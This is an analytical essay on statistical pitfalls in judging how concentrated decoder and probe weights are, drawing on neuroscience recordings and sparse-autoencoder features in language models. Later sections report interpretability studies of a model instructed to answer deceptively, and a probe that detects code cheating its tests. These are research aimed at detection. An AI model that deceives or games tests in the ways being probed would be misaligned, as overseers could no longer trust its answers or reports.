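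Yang and colleagues found that the directions for stimulus, choice and action were close to orthogonal in a population of several thousand neurons. Random directions in that space also have cosines of around 0.02, so near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence that the brain keeps the three signals apart.

Other population structure can also be a by-product of simpler facts. Neural activity changes smoothly over time, neurons are correlated with one another, and similar conditions evoke similar responses. Sorting smoothed noise by the time of each neuron's peak produces an orderly sequence. A surrogate population controls for such effects at once:

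1. Arrange the data as a three-way table of time points, neurons and conditions.
2. Compute the mean and covariance across time points, across neurons and across conditions.
3. Draw random tables that have these means and covariances on average and are otherwise as random as possible.
4. Run the complete analysis on every random table, including any dimension reduction, clustering or sorting, and compare the results with the real one.

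Shuffling is a poor substitute because shuffling the conditions separately for each neuron destroys the correlations between neurons, and shuffling time points destroys smoothness. The real data would then differ from the null merely because they are smooth or correlated. ePAIRS lies between the two approaches because its surrogates keep the covariance across conditions and times but draw each neuron independently.

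### Sparseness of decoder weights

Measuring the groups in a population is different from measuring a decoder's weights, and researchers who study weights have not always used a null model for them. In *The Dorsal Visual System Predicts Future and Remembers Past Eye Position*, Morris, Bremmer and Krekelberg (2016) trained two linear decoders to track a monkey's gaze from 276 neurons in four visual areas, one for horizontal position and one for vertical. To see how sparse the code was, they averaged the absolute values of each neuron's two weights and scaled these "pooling weights" to add up to 1, so a neuron with a pooling weight of 0.05 supplies 5% of the total.

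Their methods describe a histogram of the pooling weights, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the trials, but no null distribution for it. A simple baseline assumes that all the weights are independent normal numbers:

| Area | Neurons | Even share | Typical largest pooling weight by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral intraparietal | 74 | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| Ventral intraparietal | 107 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
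| Middle temporal and medial superior temporal | 95 | 1.1% | 2.7% |

By chance, the largest weight is about two and a half times the average, and 18% of neurons have less than half the average weight. A completely unspecialised population would therefore produce a histogram with many small weights and a short tail.

Two choices in the analysis make the weights look more evenly spread. Averaging the horizontal and vertical weights hides neurons that contribute to decoding only one direction. Morris and colleagues also fitted their decoders with ridge regression. They describe it as encouraging sparseness, but its L2 penalty spreads weight across neurons. The penalty probably had a strong effect, because the neurons' firing rates were highly correlated over time and each decoder was fitted to only 130 time points. A better null would refit the decoders, with the same penalty, to random target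 signals as smooth as the eye's movement.

Differences in response strength cause the opposite error. If half of 515 neurons respond three times as strongly as the others, and the mixtures are random, the participation ratio of a difference-of-means decoder falls from about 172 to about 105. The PAIRS result doesn't change, because PAIRS ignores the length of each vector. So a decoder can be concentrated even when the population passes the test for randomness. Standardising the activity before training removes much of this difference.

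Osako and colleagues fitted a mixture model that divided the prefrontal neurons into four clusters, then compared the absolute classifier weights of each cluster. One cluster contributed most to classifiers for the tone, and another to classifiers for what the mouse had to remember. The clustering used responses to the same tones, in the same periods, as the classifiers did, so this is less direct evidence than it appears that a decoder relies on specialised neurons.

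A population without groups would show a similar pattern. Suppose that each neuron's sensitivities to tone and choice are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and a researcher sorts the neurons into a "tone group" and a "choice group" by which sensitivity is larger in absolute value. This sorting alone gives the tone group 71% of a tone decoder's absolute weight and 82% of its squared weight, although the group has only half of the neurons.

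A suitable null draws populations with the data's covariance, adds trial-to-trial noise like that of the real neurons, fits the same number of clusters to each population, and trains the same classifiers. The leading cluster in the real data has to hold a larger share than the leading cluster in these populations. The same procedure applies to a language model's layer. If a researcher trains probes for 20 properties, each unit has a vector of 20 weights, and the angles between these vectors can show whether the layer has specialised units. Probes on correlated units should all use the same penalty, and the surrogates should come from probes retrained on shuffled labels, because the penalty and the correlations can give units similar weights regardless of the properties.

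## Keeping, removing and ablating the top features

A concentration test measures how much of a classifier's weight is on a few features. It does not show whether those features are enough to classify with, whether the classifier needs them, or whether the brain or language model uses them. Researchers can test these questions, respectively, by keeping only the top k features, by removing them and keeping the rest, and by ablating them while the network runs. Keeping and removing need only recorded activations, so they come first.

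A simple case shows that weight and accuracy are only loosely related. Suppose a difference-of-means classifier labels 99% of inputs correctly, and its units are uncorrelated and normally distributed, with the same variance in both classes. When only some units are kept, the distance between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations of the score, is proportional to the square root of the share of squared weight that remains.

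| Top-ten share of squared weight | Accuracy with only the top ten | Accuracy without the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 66% | 99% |
| 40% | 93% | 96% |
| 90% | 99% | 77% |

A top-ten share of 40% is far above chance in a layer of 3,584 units, but this classifier is more accurate without its top ten units than with only those ten. Real units are correlated, so researchers have to measure these accuracies rather than calculate them from the weights.

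### Keeping the top k

There are two ways to keep the top k features. Freezing leaves their weights unchanged and sets all others to zero, which measures how much of the original classifier's performance comes from the k kept weights. Refitting trains a new classifier on the k features alone, which measures how much information they hold about the labels.

Freezing the weights and refitting them can give very different results. In the earlier example of copied units, the target is A + B, ten identical units record A with a weight of 0.1 each, and one unit records B with a weight of 1. The top two units are the one for B and any one of the copies of A. With frozen weights, their score has a correlation of 0.77 with the target. Refitting raises the weight on the copy to 1 and the correlation to 1.00. This is possible because the two units hold all the information in the target, even though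 the original classifier spread the weight on A over ten units.

Freezing also shifts the average score, so the researcher has to reset the constant or use a measure such as AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the examples.

Hallinen, Dempsey and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding locomotion from population neural activity in moving C. elegans*, recorded most of the 188 neurons in each roundworm's head as it crawled, and trained linear decoders with a ridge penalty to estimate its velocity and body curvature. Each neuron had one weight for its activity and another for how fast its activity was changing. They then added neurons in order of weight, keeping the relative sizes of the weights fixed, until the restricted decoder reached 90% of the full decoder's performance. Across 11 worms, with a median of 121 recorded neurons, this took a median of 27 neurons for velocity and 31 for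 curvature.

As a baseline, if the neurons were uncorrelated and equally variable, and the weights were normally distributed, the decoder would need about 59% of the neurons, or 71 of 121. In the recording that Hallinen and colleagues describe in most detail, the weights look normally distributed, yet 13 of 134 neurons were enough for velocity and 4 for curvature. A concentration test on those weights would probably find nothing unusual. So few neurons were probably enough because the neurons were correlated or differed in how much they varied, and neither can be seen from the weights alone.

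Hallinen and colleagues also concluded that largely distinct groups of neurons carry information about velocity and curvature, because the two groups shared a median of 7 neurons. But random selections of 27 and 31 neurons from 121 would share 27 × 31 / 121, or 6.9, on average. The overlap is about what we would expect if a neuron's importance for velocity were unrelated to its importance for curvature, so it is not evidence that the worm keeps the two groups apart.

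Hallinen and colleagues also provided a baseline for the decoder's performance by recording worms whose neurons contained a fluorescent protein that does not respond to calcium, so the recordings contained no neural signal. Decoders for these worms still explained a median of 30% of the variance in velocity on held-out data, compared with 56% in the ordinary worms. For curvature, the figures were 4% and 29%. Some of the 27 velocity neurons may therefore rank highly because of artefacts from the worm's movement.

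The order in which neurons are added to a decoder affects what its performance curve can show. In *Multicentric tracking of multiple agents by anterior cingulate cortex*, Yoo, Tu and Hayden (2021) recorded 167 neurons in two monkeys that steered a circle around a screen to catch prey and avoid predators. They added neurons to the decoder in random order, and decoding of the positions kept improving with no sign of levelling off. They took this as evidence of a distributed code, because they expected the curve to level off early if only a small group of neurons mattered.

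When neurons are added in random order, a small informative group makes average accuracy rise gradually rather than plateau early. If one neuron out of 167 held all the information, a random set of n neurons would include it with probability n/167, so average accuracy would rise in a straight line until every neuron was included. An early plateau suggests that many neurons carry the same information. Yoo and colleagues' finding that about 65% of the neurons responded to the position of the monkey's own circle is better evidence for a distributed code.

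### Sparse probing against the whole layer

Kantamneni and colleagues selected SAE features using only the training examples and refitted a classifier on them. They compared it with five methods that used the whole layer's activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored the classifiers on separate test data.

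The SAE classifiers rarely performed best with plenty of balanced data, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested harder conditions in which a few meaningful features might help. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, the SAE features did not meaningfully improve performance in any of these conditions, although they were selected on validation data for up to 40 of the 113 datasets.

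They also tested the classifiers on altered inputs, such as text in another language, where the SAE classifiers often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. For detecting the phrase "living room", the eight features with the largest difference between classes included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. They asked a language model to rank the eight by relevance, and the classifier with only the top-ranked feature had an AUROC 0.024 higher on the altered text than the one with all eight. For recognising politicians among historical figures, they concluded that all eight features were necessary.

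A good score from k features does not validate the dictionary either. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries came close to a trained SAE on sparse probing. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports competitive scores for independent component analysis, an older method that looks for directions along which the data are least like a normal distribution. Keeping k features tests whether a small set is enough, but several dictionaries may contain such a set.

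### Removing the top k

If the classifier still works after a researcher removes its top k features and retrains it, the remaining features carry much the same information. The table combines this test with the result of keeping only the top k features and retraining.

| Top k alone | Everything except the top k | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | The information sits in the k features |
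| Accurate | Accurate | The k features are enough, but others can replace them |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The k features are neither enough nor necessary |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The classifier needs the k features together with others |

Readers usually take the claim that ten features explain a classifier to mean the first row of the table, but an accurate classifier on ten features fits the second row equally well.

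A classifier retrained without the top features can be accurate even if the original relied on them, because retraining moves their weight to correlated features. In the example with ten copies of A, removing one copy and refitting does not lower accuracy, although the original classifier used that copy. To measure reliance on the removed features, the researcher should set their weights to zero in the original classifier and leave the other weights frozen.

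Neuroscientists call this kind of test neuron dropping. Kim, Panichello and Moore (2026) used it in *Condition-Dependent Noise Correlations without Condition-Dependent Spike Counts* on recordings from the prefrontal cortex of three monkeys, with an average of 329 neurons per session. The monkeys saw a cue at one of eight locations, remembered the location, and then looked towards it. Kim and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict the cue's location, ranked the neurons by average absolute weight, and removed them one at a time, starting with the highest and retraining after each removal, until none were left. They classed the neurons removed before accuracy first became indistinguishable from chance (12.5%) as selective and the rest as non-selective.

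The selective neurons made up 47% of the total for the cue period, 44% for the memory period and 57% for the eye movement. No small group of heavily weighted neurons was indispensable. Kim and colleagues excluded sessions in which accuracy never fell to chance. Information was probably spread most widely in those sessions, so excluding them makes the information look more concentrated than it was.

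Removing a feature can lower average accuracy only slightly yet make the classifier fail completely on some inputs. In the worm recording with 134 neurons, one heavily weighted neuron showed peaks at two of the worm's bends towards its belly, and another showed peaks at four others. Removing either neuron might barely change average accuracy but make the classifier miss certain bends altogether. Checking errors by type of input, as well as the overall score, can reveal such failures.

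### Ranking and scoring on the same data

Kim and colleagues ranked the neurons by their weights averaged over all ten cross-validation folds, so the trials used to test the smaller decoders had also influenced the choice of which neurons to remove. This mistake exaggerates the importance of the top features, whether a researcher keeps or removes them.

Suppose that none of 16,384 features carries any information about the labels, and there are 100 examples of each class. A researcher uses all 200 examples to pick the ten features whose averages differ most between the classes. She then runs ten-fold cross-validation on a difference-of-means classifier with those ten features. The accuracy will be about 78%, although the true accuracy is 50%. Cross-validation overestimates the accuracy because she also used the held-out examples to select the features.

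Removing the top features biases accuracy in the other direction. Suppose that 330 neurons carry no information and there are again 100 trials per class. If the researcher removes the half with the largest differences between classes, the cross-validated accuracy of the remaining neurons falls to about 6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. These neurons have almost equal class averages over the whole dataset, so if one class has the higher average in the training trials, it must have the lower one in the held-out trials. The decoder therefore systematically misclassifies the held-out trials.

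The neurons in Kim and colleagues' recordings did carry information, so the distortion was probably milder. But accuracy would still have reached chance too early, and some of the neurons they classed as non-selective may carry information about the location. This matters because their main result concerns correlations between non-selective neurons.

A safe procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the examples into training and test parts. Keep related examples, such as versions of one statement or neighbouring moments of a recording, in the same part.
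2. Use only the training part to train the full classifier, rank the features, choose k and refit.
3. Score the reduced classifier on the test part.
4. Repeat with other divisions, and report the average score and how often each feature made the list.

Kantamneni and colleagues separated the data in this way. They note that choosing the best of many SAEs by its test score could have made SAEs seem better than the ordinary methods. Hallinen and colleagues tested their full decoders on held-out data, but they used the entire recording, including the 60% on which they had trained the decoder, to score the curves for 90% of full performance. Their counts of 27 and 31 neurons therefore partly reflect how well the decoder fits its training data.

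### A feature with little weight and high accuracy

A feature can predict the labels almost as well as the whole classifier while pointing in a very different direction. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied questions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, could not answer correctly. The model declined to answer 147 of them and gave a confident wrong answer to 402. Kazei trained a probe to distinguish the two cases using the activation just before the answer began, and it reached an AUROC of 0.944.

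Among the 32,768 features of an SAE for this model, one fired on every refusal and on about half of the wrong answers. It is linked to the word "as", and almost all the refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the probe's weight vector w. The best chance match in a dictionary of this size in 2,048 dimensions would be about 0.095, so the alignment is unusual. But the feature accounts for only 0.16², or 2.6%, of the squared length of w, so no test of concentration would identify it as an explanation of the probe, even though projecting the activation onto this one direction gave an AUROC of 0.895.

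Two directions at a wide angle can give similar scores if the activations along them rise and fall together. For example, two units that carry the same signal with a little noise have perpendicular axes but almost perfectly correlated values. Combining the feature with the probe did not improve on the probe's AUROC of 0.944, so the feature added no information that the probe lacked.

Kazei found the feature using the same questions that were used to compute its AUROC of 0.895, so selection may have raised the score a little. Selection can't account for most of the gap between 0.895 and the chance level of 0.5, though. With 147 refusals and 402 wrong answers, the AUROC of an uninformative feature has a standard deviation of about 0.028 around 0.5, so the best of 32,768 such features would reach only about 0.62.

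The feature also had a stronger effect on the model than the probe direction. Kazei added each direction to the activations for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. Along the feature's direction, adding a vector about half as long as the activation made all 30 answers start with a typical refusal word. The probe direction needed a vector about twice as long to do nearly as well. Only about 30% of the answers then turned into actual refusals. Forcing the model to start with "As", without changing its activations, led to refusals at a similar rate, 37%. The feature therefore seems to control the first word more than the decision to refuse.

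Low alignment is therefore not enough to dismiss a feature. The evidence comes from one small model, and the SAE explained only half of the variance in these activations.

### Ablating features inside the model

Accuracy tests show what information the features hold, but a language model may not use that information. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether it does, for their truth probe, by removing features while the model ran. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true/false questions deceptively. The questions used affirmative and negated statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. They recorded the layer 20 activation at the last prompt token, just before the model answered. Their probe was the truth direction, with no penalty to tune.

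They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by the size of their alignment with the probe, and again by gradient. The gradient score is how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with a small change in the feature's activation, averaged in absolute value over the statements. The table shows how many features the two lists had in common.

| Length of each list (k) | Features on both lists | Expected by chance (k²/M) |
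|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 22 | 2.44 |

Each of the k features on one list has a probability of k/M of also being on a random list of k of the M features, so the overlap expected by chance is k²/M. For k = 16 and M = 16,384, this is 256/16,384, or about 0.016. Two or more shared features would occur by chance about once in 9,000 cases.

The ratio to chance is a poor summary of such an overlap because it depends on the length of the lists and the size of the dictionary. It falls from 128 for lists of 16 to 9 for lists of 200, while the shared fraction stays between 11% and 14%. In a dictionary of a million features, two shared features out of 16 would be about 7,800 times the chance level. The lists overlap far more than random lists would, but about seven in eight of the features most aligned with the probe are not among those the model's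 answer is most sensitive to.

Random lists are also an easy null to beat, because some features may align well with almost any direction that resembles real activations. A stricter test would rank the features by their alignment with covariance-matched random directions and count how many of the top-ranked ones appear on the gradient list.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated sets of 16 features. The shared set contained features that ranked high on both lists, and the activation-aware set contained features they chose by contribution to the probe's score.

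| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware set | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared set | 12.1% | 5% |
| Top 16 by alignment | 6.1% | 16% |
| Top 16 by gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The effect on the probe is a poor guide to the effect on the model. The 16 most aligned features changed the probe's score three times as much as the shared set but flipped half as many answers. They also made up more of the activation's length (13.9%, against 5.7% for the shared set), so the size of the change to the activation doesn't explain why they flipped fewer answers. The gradient ranking alone was no better than alignment. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but removing a feature can change the activation a lot.

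The advantage of the shared set was smaller on new data. When Tiwari and colleagues derived the probe and the rankings from half of the statements and ablated features on the other half, the shared set of 28 features flipped 12.2% of answers. An equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%, and random features flipped 1.0%. They fitted the activation-aware set to the full collection of activations, so its 17.6% is not a held-out result. This probably inflated the figure only slightly, because they fitted the set to reproduce the probe's score, not to flip answers.

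In a separate comparison, removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers. The figure was 12.1% for the shared set, 6.8% for the top 16 features by alignment and 0.7% for random features. Removing the shared set therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of removing the whole direction. But more than 80% of the answers stayed the same without the direction, so the model can usually reach its answer in some other way.

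Most of the flips were from "True" to "False". In a run with 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times before the ablation. Removing the shared set changed 86 of the "True" answers to "False" and 4 of the "False" answers to "True". Accuracy, already low because of the instruction to deceive, fell from 40% to 33%. The features push the model towards saying "True", and removing them doesn't make it more honest.

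Removing more of the shared features raised the flip rate to 31% at 96 features, but the rate then fell to 10% at 126 because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Testing only one value of k, the number of features removed, could therefore make the effect look strong or weak, so a report should show the whole curve.

### What the random sets control for

The random sets had the same number of features as the chosen sets, so they control for the possibility that removing any 16 features would disturb the answers. They do not control for how often or how strongly the features fire. If 100 of 16,384 features were active on a token, a random set of 16 would contain an average of 0.1 active features, and subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing. The random sets changed the probe's score by only 0.2%, which suggests that they usually removed almost nothing.

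A stricter control would draw random sets from the features that fire on these statements, matched on the total length of what they remove. Another could compare the 18.1% for the whole probe direction with the effect of removing covariance-matched random directions. Tiwari and colleagues did rule out general damage to the output, because the model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

Their experiment did not test whether the probe is concentrated, because they did not compare the probe's alignments, top-k share or explained norm with those of random directions. We therefore don't know whether its 16 most aligned features are unusually well aligned. The ablations show that some small sets of features affect the answers much more than others, but this could also be true of a probe with a very spread-out weight direction.

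The results come mainly from one model, one layer, one dictionary and one task. Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method in another model, Qwen3-8B, on a probe for code that passes the visible tests by cheating. The method failed at the start because the SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's score. Removing 50 features flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but only 2.1% on the original ones. Researchers should therefore run the probe on both the original and reconstructed activations before interpreting its features.

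### A checklist for published claims

1. Identify whether the claim concerns weight, accuracy or use, and look for evidence of that kind. A top-k share is evidence only about weight.
2. Look for the null's average next to the observed value, and check that the null suits the training method. For a classifier with a penalty, the most suitable null is usually retraining on shuffled labels.
3. Find out when the researchers chose k, the layer and the dictionary. If they tried several, the null should include the same search.
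4. For an overlap between two lists, work out the chance level, which is k²/M for lists of equal length and k₁k₂/M otherwise. Use the number of live features for M.
5. If the researchers kept only the top k, check whether they froze or refitted the weights. Compare the accuracy with that of the whole layer as well as with random features.
6. Look for the accuracy without the top k. A claim that the classifier needs these particular features has no support if this number is missing or high.
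7. Check that the examples that ranked the features did not also score them, even through cross-validation.
8. For SAE features, look for the proportion of the classifier's score that survives the SAE's reconstruction.
9. For an ablation, check that the control features were active and removed a similar amount, that the output stayed well formed, and that the researchers report the direction of the changes.
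10. Count the models, layers, dictionaries, training seeds and penalties behind the claim. If there is only one of each, the named features may be specific to that set-up.
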